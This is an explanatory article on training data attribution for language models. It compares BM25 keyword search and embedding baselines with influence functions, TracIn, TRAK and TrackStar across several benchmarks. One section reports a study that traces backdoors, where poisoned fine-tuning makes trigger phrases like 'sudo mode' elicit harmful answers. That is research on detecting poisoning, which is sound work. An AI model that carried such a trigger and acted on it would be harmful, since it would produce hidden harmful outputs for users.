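# When cheap lexical baselines match expensive methods for explaining model behavior

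## What a cheap baseline is, and what the expensive methods compute

A language model is a neural network trained on a large collection of documents to continue text. Explaining a piece of its behavior means finding out why it produced one continuation and not another, for example why it continued "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". Researchers look for the explanation in the training data and inside the network. Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to an output, to find which documents the model learned its answer from. Inside the network, researchers study the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and try to work out what information was available when the model answered.

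Both searches take a lot of computation. The standard attribution methods need a calculation through the whole network for every training document, and methods that study activations need the model's weights and often a second network to interpret the activations. Searching the training documents for "Curie" and "Warsaw" takes much less computation and doesn't use the model at all. This keyword search is a baseline, a simple method that a more computationally demanding one ought to beat before anyone uses it. A text-only baseline is any method that works from text (prompts, answers, training documents, transcripts) and never uses the studied model's weights, gradients or activations. Examples include keyword search, a classifier trained on the words of a prompt, and a second language model that reads a transcript and guesses what is going on. A lexical baseline is a text-only baseline that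 scores texts only by the words they share.

You can test whether a method is text-only by replacing the studied model with another that gives the same answer. If the method is text-only, its scores won't change. Such a method therefore can't distinguish models that reach the same answer for different reasons. If one model learned "Warsaw" from a biography and another guessed it because Warsaw was the most common Polish city in its training data, a keyword search over the same documents returns the same list for both.

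### Keyword search with BM25

The usual lexical baseline is BM25, a ranking formula from the research behind search engines. It needs no training, which is one reason Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives for its continued wide use. Several variants exist. In the common one from the Lucene search library, the score of a document $D$ for a query $Q$ is

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{q\in Q}\;\underbrace{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_q+0.5}{n_q+0.5}\right)}_{\text{rarity}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{f_{q,D}}{f_{q,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}}_{\text{frequency, corrected for length}}$$

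The sum runs over the words $q$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_q$ is the number that contain $q$. $f_{q,D}$ is the number of times $q$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ is the document's length in words, and $L$ is the average document length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are commonly set to 1.5 and 0.75.

The rarity factor (inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word like "Curie" that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, while a word like "in" that occurs in 900,000 of them gets about 0.1.

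The frequency factor lies between 0 and 1 and rises more slowly as the count goes up. In a document of average length, it is 0.40 for one occurrence, 0.57 for two and 0.87 for ten, so repeating a word ten times does not make a document count as ten times as relevant. The parameter $b$ adjusts for length, because longer documents tend to contain more matches simply by having more text. In a document twice the average length, the factor for one occurrence falls to 0.28.

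*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) combines the words of the prompt and the answer into one bag of words. Its benchmark was the first on which BM25 beat gradient methods. For the Warsaw question, combining the words this way gives the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". In this example, the collection has four documents of eight words each, so the length correction has no effect.

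| Document | Shared words | Gives her birthplace? | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Marie, Curie, was, born, in (twice), Warsaw | yes | 1.35 |
| Marie Curie was buried in Sceaux in 1934 | Marie, Curie, was, in (twice) | no | 0.80 |
| Chopin was born in a village near Warsaw | was, born, in, Warsaw | no | 0.74 |
| Radium's discoverer was a native of Poland's capital | was | yes, in other words | 0.04 |

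"Marie", "Curie", "born" and "Warsaw" each occur in two of the four documents, so each has a rarity weight of 0.69. "In" occurs in three and has a weight of 0.36; "was" occurs in all four and has a weight of 0.11. The first document therefore scores 4 × 0.69 × 0.40 for the four rarer words, 0.36 × 0.57 for the two occurrences of "in" and 0.11 × 0.40 for "was", or 1.11 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 1.35.

The document in the last row is the only one besides the first that gives Curie's birthplace, but it scores far below a sentence about her grave and a sentence about Chopin. It shares no rare word with the query, so its whole score is the 0.04 for "was". Word order doesn't affect the score either, so "Warsaw was born in Marie Curie" would score the same as the correct sentence.

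BM25 is fast. A word absent from a document adds exactly zero to that document's score, so a program can compute all the nonzero word scores in advance and answer a query by adding up a few stored numbers. On free, readily available hardware, Lù's implementation handled between 12 and about 1,200 queries a second, depending on the collection.

### Comparing vectors, from outside the model or from inside it

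An embedding baseline is more likely to find a paraphrase. It uses an embedding model, a separate neural network trained to turn texts of similar meaning into nearby vectors (lists of numbers). The baseline runs the query and every training document through this network, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between each document's vector and the query's. The sentence about radium's discoverer may well be close to the query if the embedding model has learned the link between radium and Curie. The method is still text-only because it doesn't use the studied model.

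"Cheap" here means requiring less computation than the expensive methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large network, as one of its outside models. But each document needs only one pass through it, without gradients, and the resulting vectors can be reused for every later query and every other model trained on the same data.

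Representation similarity applies the same cosine to vectors from the studied model itself. The researcher feeds in a document and keeps a hidden state, meaning the activations of some layer. Schoenegger and Roth try both the final layer's state at the last token and its average over all tokens (the words or word pieces a model works with). This takes little compute, again a single pass per document. But the method needs the model's weights as well as the text, and the researcher has to recompute all the vectors for each new model.

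The two are easy to confuse because both go by names like "embedding-based". Akyürek and colleagues use the phrase for the studied model's own layers, while Schoenegger and Roth reserve "embedding" for outside models. Both versions assume, without any argument about cause, that a training example close to the output in some vector space probably helped to produce it.

### What an influence function computes

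Gradient methods aim to estimate a training document's causal effect, meaning how the answer would have changed if the document had not been in the training set. Measuring this directly requires removing the document and retraining, which takes one full training run per document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Their method gives a training example $z$ a tiny amount of extra weight instead of removing it, then uses calculus to work out how far the trained parameters would shift and how that shift would affect the model's output on the query.

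Two terms are needed first. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is low when the model gives the right words a high probability. The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the model's parameters, and each number gives the change in the loss for a small increase in that parameter. With $\theta$ for the trained parameters, the influence of $z$ on a query $q$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=-\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

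The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, which is why the formula has a minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. It measures how steeply that loss rises when the parameters move away from where training left them. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks movements that would worsen many other predictions more than movements that hardly affect them. The query gradient $\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}$ then converts the resulting movement into a change in the loss on "Warsaw".

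A negative result means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the query's loss, so the document helped. Multiplying the influence by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting one of $n$ training examples. Papers differ on the sign. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) omits the minus from the formula, so a helpful document gets a positive score.

Leaving out the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can reverse a ranking, as a model with two parameters shows. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (2, 0), and document B's is (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Now suppose the other training data constrain the first parameter strongly, with a curvature of 10, and the second weakly, with a curvature of 1. The inverse Hessian divides A's score by 10 and leaves B's unchanged, so B ranks first, with 1 to A's 0.2.

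The inverse Hessian is also why the method takes so much computation. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, which for eight billion parameters is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Koh and Liang estimate that building and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. They avoid constructing the matrix by using an iterative procedure to approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query gradient. The procedure runs once per query, and every training document can reuse the result. Even so, it may take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*). Every training document also needs its own gradient, with as many entries as the model has parameters.

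Most methods in use are ways of cutting one of these costs:

- The gradient dot product leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly.
- Gradient cosine also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so that a few training examples with huge gradients do not come out on top for every query. (A and B in the example above would tie at 0.71.)
- TracIn adds up gradient dot products over several saved checkpoints of the training run, as an estimate of how much the training steps on $z$ changed the loss on $q$.
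- TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the network as if it were a much simpler model, for which a good attribution formula already exists. It typically averages over a handful of trained models.
- EK-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian but treats each layer separately and builds each layer's block from two small matrices, which are easy to invert.

The derivation assumes that training reached the unique minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Language models have no unique minimum, and developers stop training before reaching any. Grosse and colleagues say that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in modern networks. They argue that the formula instead approximates how the parameters would respond to the extra example if they had to stay close to their current values and the model's other outputs had to stay nearly the same. An influence score is therefore an estimate,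 and a gradient method can do worse than keyword search because the estimate is bad, even when the causal question was the right one.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Other methods read a model's internal states instead of pointing to documents. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. People or another language model then try to label each feature, for example as "Polish cities", by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A probe, which is simpler, is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a statement is false. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model used it to produce its answer. If the property is plain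 from the prompt's wording, a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, may detect it just as well, so it is the natural text-only baseline for this family of methods.

### Support and influence

A document supports an answer if it states or entails what the model said. It influences the answer if training on it, or removing it from the training data, changes the model's output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) calls support corroborative attribution and influence contributive attribution. Its criticism that two research communities use "attribution" without a qualifier to mean different things has some merit. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024), for instance, uses the word only for support.

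A page can often support a fact without having influenced the model. An encyclopedia page written after training ended may say that Curie was born in Warsaw, but it cannot have taught the model anything. Even a page in the training set may have little influence, because removing it changes little if five hundred others state the same fact. Akyürek and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call saturation. When a model has already learned a fact before the stretch of training under study, its loss on that fact is near zero and so are the gradients, which leaves a gradient method almost nothing to measure.

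More strangely, a passage may influence an answer without supporting it. Chang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Lars Johansson speaks the following language", with the answer "Swedish". Their gradient method's top-ranked training passage is a genealogical note that doesn't mention languages and is about a different man, Lars Johan Larsson, who married a Sofia Johansdotter. If the ranking is right, passages like this one raise the probability of "Swedish" by strengthening an association between such names and Sweden, and a keyword search for the stated fact would have no basis for ranking them highly.

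Someone checking whether an answer is true needs documents that support it, but someone who wants to change the model's behavior by changing its training data needs to know which documents influenced that behavior. A list of documents that agree with the model may be of little help for this.

### How tests score a ranking

Two measures from information retrieval apply when a benchmark comes with a list of correct documents for each query. Recall@k is, in one definition, the share of the correct documents that appear among the top $k$. In another, which Chang and colleagues use, it is the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top $k$. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes for each query one divided by the rank of the first correct document, and averages over the set of queries $\mathcal{Q}$:

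$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q\in \mathcal{Q}}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Two of the four documents about Warsaw give Curie's birthplace, and we count those two as correct. BM25 ranks one of them first and the other, a paraphrase, last, so Recall@2 is 0.5 by the first definition and 1 by the second, and the reciprocal rank is 1. The paraphrase's low rank reduces only the first of these figures. If we remove the top-ranked document, the paraphrase is the only correct one left, and the reciprocal rank drops to 1/3, the lowest possible with three documents. Keyword search's score on a benchmark can therefore depend on whether the correct documents repeat the query's wording.

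These measures are also limited by the list of correct documents. If "correct" means that a document states the fact, a high score shows that a method finds supporting documents, but not whether those documents influenced the model.

The test for influence is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much its behavior changes. The control is to remove the same number of random examples, since two training runs on identical data can differ. Koh and Liang remove one example at a time and compare the predicted change in loss with the actual change. Park and colleagues train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the summed scores of the included examples predict which models will have the higher output. A few hundred models are enough for this, which is feasible for small networks but not for pretraining a large one. For large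 models, Chang and colleagues instead train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and record how much the probability of the answer changes. This measures what a document adds at the end of training, which may differ from what it contributed when the model first trained on it.

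## Tracing facts to fine-tuning data: keyword search wins the first benchmark

Researchers first used influence functions on language to study text classifiers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied them to BERT, a small language model from Google. They made BERT a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In one task, natural language inference, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second. To check the influence scores, they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest influence on a prediction and retrained the classifier. Its confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6%, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

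The influential examples often looked nothing like the query. For the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", the top supporting example had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. In both pairs, the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. The classifier may have learned to treat repeated words as a sign of entailment, though Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern among influential examples doesn't prove that the model used it. The two pairs share almost no words with each other, so BM25 would probably not have ranked the training example highly.

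Scoring 10,000 training examples for one query took Han and colleagues about ten minutes. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether a simpler method would suffice by comparing influence functions and related gradient methods with representation similarity. For each of 50 test sentences, they removed the training examples each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the original prediction dropped.

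| Drop in probability | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Influence functions | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Best similarity measure | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Neither approach does better throughout, but similarity took under 0.0001 seconds per query, while influence functions over the top five layers took about five minutes. The table's results come from a faster version of influence functions that covers only the last layer and takes under 0.01 seconds. The two versions ranked examples very similarly, so the five-minute version probably wouldn't have done much better.

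The low-compute method that did well here used the classifier's own hidden states, not just the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for the word-repetition shortcut by measuring how much the premise and hypothesis overlapped in the top-ranked training example. The overlap was 0.40 for random examples and 0.56 for the best measures based on hidden states. It was only 0.38 or 0.39 with vectors from an outside embedding model, which contain no information about which shortcut this classifier learned.

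### How the fact-tracing benchmark works

Facts are harder to trace than sentiment labels because nobody knows which pretraining documents a model learned a given fact from. Akyürek and colleagues therefore fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, on new facts, so that they knew which examples contained each one. Their benchmark, FTRACE, has one set of real facts and one of invented facts.

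The real facts come from T-REx, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labeled with the facts they express. Each of the 1.56 million training examples hides the subject or object of a fact, and the model is trained to fill it in. The queries are short template sentences such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", with the answer "BBC". A training example counts as correct if its sentence expresses the same fact as the query. To focus on facts learned in fine-tuning, the main test uses only queries whose answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards.

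This definition of "correct" helps keyword search. T-REx marks where the subject and object appear in each sentence, so a correct sentence names both, and the BM25 query usually does too. Sentences that teach a fact indirectly don't count. The researchers give the example of a model that could infer Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. The labels also mark which sentences support a fact, not which ones influence the model. Park and colleagues later found that removing the labeled sentences and retraining did less damage than removing the ones TRAK picked.

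The researchers created the invented facts by randomly linking 5,000 made-up entities through 37 relations, such as "was born in". Each entity has four spellings ("4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity", "entity-IV") and each relation has two wordings, so a correct example often shares few words with the query. The model answered none of these queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

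### The scores

TracIn, the gradient method in the test, used cosines instead of dot products and three checkpoints from either pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers also tried representation similarity, the sum of its scores and TracIn's, and a crude rule that gives the same score to every training example with the right answer. Akyürek and colleagues report these results, with MRR here on a scale from 0 to 1:

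| Method | Real facts, MRR | Real facts, Recall@10 | Invented facts, MRR | Invented facts, share of top 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 61% | 0.88 | 52% |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.49 | 56% | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.62 | 58% | – | – |
| Representation similarity, fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 58% | 0.996 | 97% |
| TracIn plus similarity, pretrained model | 0.68 | 62% | – | – |
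| Same answer | 0.15 | 10% | 0.36 | 30% |

On real facts, BM25 had the best MRR, even though it ran with default settings and the researchers had tuned the other methods. Its lead was clear at the top of the ranking but disappeared further down, and on Recall@10 the combination of TracIn and similarity matched BM25 within the margin of error.

TracIn went wrong, for example, on the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (piano). BM25's top result was a sentence about a piano piece by the composer Kenneth Leighton. TracIn's top result was about someone who attended Leighton Park School, and its second was about a priest named Kenneth Bray. Both share a name with the query, as a keyword match would, but neither is about Kenneth Leighton.

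The order reverses on invented facts. BM25 still does fairly well, perhaps because each query has 62 correct examples on average and some use the query's spellings.

### Saturation and sensitivity to settings

Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of TracIn's weakness on real facts to saturation. The gradient of the usual training loss on a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. At *p* = 0.99, this factor is a fiftieth of its value at *p* = 0.5. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed the factor by changing the loss. The main test excludes facts the model clearly knew before fine-tuning, but mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the right answer may have been near the top of the model's guesses even when it was not in the first three. Pretraining may also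 have spread the influence over many similar sentences, leaving a weak signal from each.

The invented facts remove these problems, and TracIn's score rises to 1.00. But they also reduce the word overlap that helps BM25, so the reversal doesn't show how much of the original gap came from saturation. Another comparison in the paper fits the explanation badly. TracIn scored higher with pretraining checkpoints for facts learned in fine-tuning (0.62 against 0.49), and higher with fine-tuning checkpoints for facts learned in pretraining (0.64 against 0.54). If gradients were most informative while the model was learning the fact, both differences should go the other way.

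The other difficulty was sensitivity to settings that few users would think about:

- Dividing each gradient by its length raised the MRR by 0.33 with pretraining checkpoints, but only by 0.03 with fine-tuning checkpoints.
- Rescaling the gradients as the training algorithm had done raised it by 0.07 and 0.04. With fine-tuning checkpoints it also added 11 percentage points to Recall@10.
- Including the end-of-sentence token lowered the MRR by 0.25 with pretraining checkpoints and raised it by about 0.06 with fine-tuning checkpoints.

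With fine-tuning checkpoints, most of the changes in MRR are about as large as the margin of error. With pretraining checkpoints, including one token lowers TracIn's MRR by more than the 0.15 gap between it and BM25. When Park and colleagues repeated the real-fact test with a smaller version of mT5, BM25 scored 0.77 again, while TracIn scored 0.09 and their own method, TRAK, scored 0.42.

TracIn and representation similarity both did best when they used only the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector before the network considers context. For representation similarity, this amounts to averaging word vectors without regard to word order, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from lexical similarity. TracIn's embedding gradients do carry information from the rest of the network, but a text's gradient is nonzero only in the table rows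 for tokens it contains, so only the tokens that two texts share contribute to their score. The best version of TracIn was therefore also matching words, with weights that came from the model.

### What the candidate pool does to the comparison

For each query, Akyürek and colleagues used TracIn to rank only a pool of training examples, made up of all the correct ones, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. Scoring a pool took about 15 minutes. At that rate, scoring the full training set of 1.56 million examples would take around six weeks per query.

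Ranking only the examples in the pool leaves BM25's score unchanged, because the pool contains everything BM25 would have put in its top 100. It can only raise the other methods' scores. Suppose TracIn ranks a correct sentence third in a pool of 380. If one in every 100,000 of the 1.56 million examples outside the pool would have scored higher, about 16 more examples would rank above the sentence, and its reciprocal rank would fall from 0.33 to 0.05. The pool also contains many texts that BM25 could wrongly rank highly, but the texts TracIn is most likely to wrongly rank highly are probably outside it.

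So BM25's win on real facts is solid, since TracIn lost despite having an advantage. TracIn's win on invented facts is less certain, because its perfect score is only an upper bound. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which scored every training example for each query, suggests how large TracIn's advantage may be. On the real facts, TracIn got an F1 (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.02, and BM25 got 0.40. The paper's own method improved on BM25's F1 by more than 80%.

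In *Under the Influence* (2026), the best gradient method did beat BM25 on facts, but at most 35% of its top ten results were correct. The study ranks training texts by a contrast in influence, and for facts the BM25 version of this contrast depends only on the answer word.

In a real pretraining corpus, nobody can add all the correct documents to the pool, and a lexical filter may discard them. Grosse and colleagues used such a filter in some of their work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they first selected the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores (their version was a slightly modified BM25) and computed influence only for those. They warn that this "significantly biases the results". If two queries bring up different influential texts, the difference may come from the filter.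 The filter also hides texts that are related to the query in substance but share few words with it, and a gradient method can't recover them because it only reorders what the keyword search found.

For most of their work they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, reusing each sequence's gradient for many queries. They also estimated how many sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries it was about 5 million, 500 times as many as the filter kept. Judged by the influence function's scores, keyword search was a very efficient way to find influential text.

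Lexical filtering may become less efficient as models grow. In one query, an AI assistant rejects a proposed trade-off between being helpful and being harmless, saying it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequence used the same phrase in a passage about parody and the information age. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives. A lexical filter is more likely to miss texts like the second.

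### Influence functions on larger fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, moved the comparison to two chat models with about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the models on mixed datasets and checked whether each method's top-ranked example belonged to the same category as the test prompt. In the first task, the category was harmful answers hidden among harmless ones. The second used types of emotion, grammar exercise or arithmetic problem. The third used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that trigger harmful answers after poisoned training. Two of the three gradient methods approximated the inverse Hessian and the third left it out. These are the results for Llama 2:

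| Task | Gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, half of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Grammar, 10 classes | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98–99% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

The large gap applies only to the top-ranked example. On Mistral, with 8% harmful data, similarity ranked a harmful example first 96% of the time. Its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples, compared with about 11% for the gradient methods. The formulas for the gradient methods also don't divide by gradient length, the change that helped most on FTRACE.

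Li and colleagues assume that examples from the same category are the influential ones. They tested this in part by fine-tuning on the examples each method selected, and those selected by similarity produced better models on the emotion and grammar tasks. They did not include a keyword baseline, but one might have done well. One harmful query began with "Give step-by-step instructions", as did the example that similarity ranked first, and a search for "sudo mode" would find a good share of the poisoned prompts.

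They give three reasons for the failure. The first is damping, a constant added to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. If the constant is large compared with the curvature, the inverse Hessian barely changes the ranking. In the earlier example with two parameters, documents A and B scored 0.2 and 1. With damping of 100 they score 2/110 and 1/101, so A comes first again, as it did without the Hessian. This would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian scored so similarly, but it may not hold for every approximation. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched their reference measure of influence better than the gradient dot product did on a model with 810 million parameters.

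The second reason is that fine-tuning has no clear end point, and the accuracy of the gradient methods changed erratically from checkpoint to checkpoint. The third is that changes in parameters may not track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful data did (0.13), but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless data and 91 points after the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because their scores depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size.

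## Tracing facts through a pretraining corpus: finding support versus finding influence

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, from far more text than the 2022 benchmark contains. Chang and colleagues developed a gradient method, TrackStar, to trace facts at that scale. They pretrained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar then ranked every passage for each query, without first narrowing them down with a keyword search.

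The queries are 5,415 facts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA". Some appear in C4 fewer than ten times and others more than 100,000 times. The model gets about 1,600 of the facts wrong, but the main tests use the correct answer when retrieving texts, even in those cases.

### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar starts from the gradient of the loss on a passage and changes it in four steps:

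1. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size during training, which the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) already records. Without this correction, a few parameters with very large gradients could dominate every comparison.
2. It compresses the result by random projection, from billions of numbers to 65,536.
3. It applies an estimate of the inverse Hessian, which shrinks the directions in which many texts have large gradients. The estimate mixes gradients from the training texts with gradients from the queries. Every query about a country contains the phrase "is located in the following country", and with training texts alone, the top results often imitated the phrase instead of matching the fact.
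4. It divides the result by its length, so that the score of two texts is a cosine.

In symbols, with $V$ for the optimizer's estimate of the average squared gradient, $P$ for the projection and $R$ for the mixed Hessian estimate, the score is

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Each of the two texts contributes a factor of $R^{-1/2}$, and their product is the inverse Hessian in the usual influence formula. TrackStar's gradient covers all parameters except the embedding layer. The best version of TracIn on the 2022 benchmark used only that layer, so it depended on shared tokens more directly than TrackStar does.

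The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 TB. Researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every later query to the same model.

### Keyword search finds more support, TrackStar more influence

Chang and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, the candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with T-REx labels showing which sentences state which fact (an average of 2.5 sentences per fact). The model trained only on C4, so it may never have seen some of these sentences. In the second, the candidates were all the passages in C4. These have no labels, so a separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage entailed the fact.

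To measure influence, they took the extra training step described earlier, which they call a tail-patch, on each retrieved text. The score is the resulting change in the answer's probability, averaged over the top ten texts for each query. Gecko, in the tables, is a separate embedding model from Google.

| Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | +0.52% | – | – |
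| BM25 | +0.41% | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | +0.31% | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| TRAK | −0.02% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient dot product (projection only) | +0.35% | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| + unit normalization | +0.65% | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| + normalization and Hessian | +0.85% | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| + normalization and optimizer correction | +0.71% | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| + all three, Hessian from training texts only | +0.87% | 0.295 | 0.406 |
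| TrackStar (all three, mixed Hessian) | +0.90% | 0.365 | 0.496 |

| All of C4 | Tail-patch | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product, optimizer correction | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Gradient cosine, optimizer correction | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |

Both text-only baselines are much better than TrackStar at finding support. The T-REx labels rely partly on string matching, which helps BM25, but BM25's lead in MRR is even larger on C4, where a model judged the passages. TrackStar beats both baselines on tail-patch scores, and its texts raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's. This also held when the researchers reworded the queries in two other ways.

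Unit normalization matters most. Without it, the top results on C4 were often long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients. The optimizer correction and the ordinary Hessian estimate have much the same effect, and using both adds little to using one. Mixing the queries into the Hessian estimate raises the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 but hardly changes the tail-patch score, so it mostly helps TrackStar find support. This mixing also requires a set of similar queries, which someone investigating a single strange answer may not have.

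TRAK's result shows how much a small candidate pool can inflate a score. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as in earlier work, its MRR was 0.401, close to the published figure. With all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attribute this mainly to missing normalization and to TRAK's use of a confidence weight for each whole example instead of each token.

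### Does the tail-patch favor gradient methods?

A tail-patch takes a single gradient step, and gradient methods try to predict the effect of such steps. Suppose the step is small, with learning rate $\eta$, and the optimizer divides the gradient of passage $z$ by $\sqrt{V}$. To a first approximation, the log probability of the answer to query $q$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p(q)\approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

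This is a gradient dot product. Apart from the projection, it is almost the same as the one TrackStar computes before its last two steps, though TrackStar corrects both gradients instead of one. If the approximation were exact, ranking texts by this product would give the best possible tail-patch score. BM25 doesn't use gradients, so part of TrackStar's lead over it may come from the test measuring nearly the same quantity that TrackStar computes.

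However, the advantage doesn't guarantee a better score. The plain dot product scored below BM25 in both tests, and almost zero on C4. Chang and colleagues were surprised that normalization raised the tail-patch score, since it discards texts with large gradients, and they suggest that it removes noise. Another explanation may be their optimizer, Adafactor, which normally limits the size of each update. If it did so here, a text with a huge gradient would move the parameters no further than many others.

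The number of texts doesn't explain the gap either. The top-ranked sentence alone gave +0.81% for BM25 and +1.90% for TrackStar, about the same ratio as before. Using only that sentence avoids averaging over BM25's top ten on T-REx, where most sentences must be wrong because there are only 2.5 correct ones per fact, which could lower its average.

Whether the model already gets a fact right makes more of a difference. For facts it gets right, labeled sentences raise the probability by 0.32% and TrackStar's sentences raise it by 0.69%. For facts it gets wrong, the figures are 1.10% and 1.42%. TrackStar's sentences therefore have 2.2 times the effect of sentences that state the fact when the model gets it right, but only 1.3 times when the model gets it wrong. The likely reason is saturation, meaning that a sentence can add little when the model already gets the fact right.

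*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the tail-patch score as a measure of "direct, causal impact". The score does measure the causal effect of one more exposure at the end of training, because researchers compute it by training the model on the text, but it may not measure the text's original effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly points out that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

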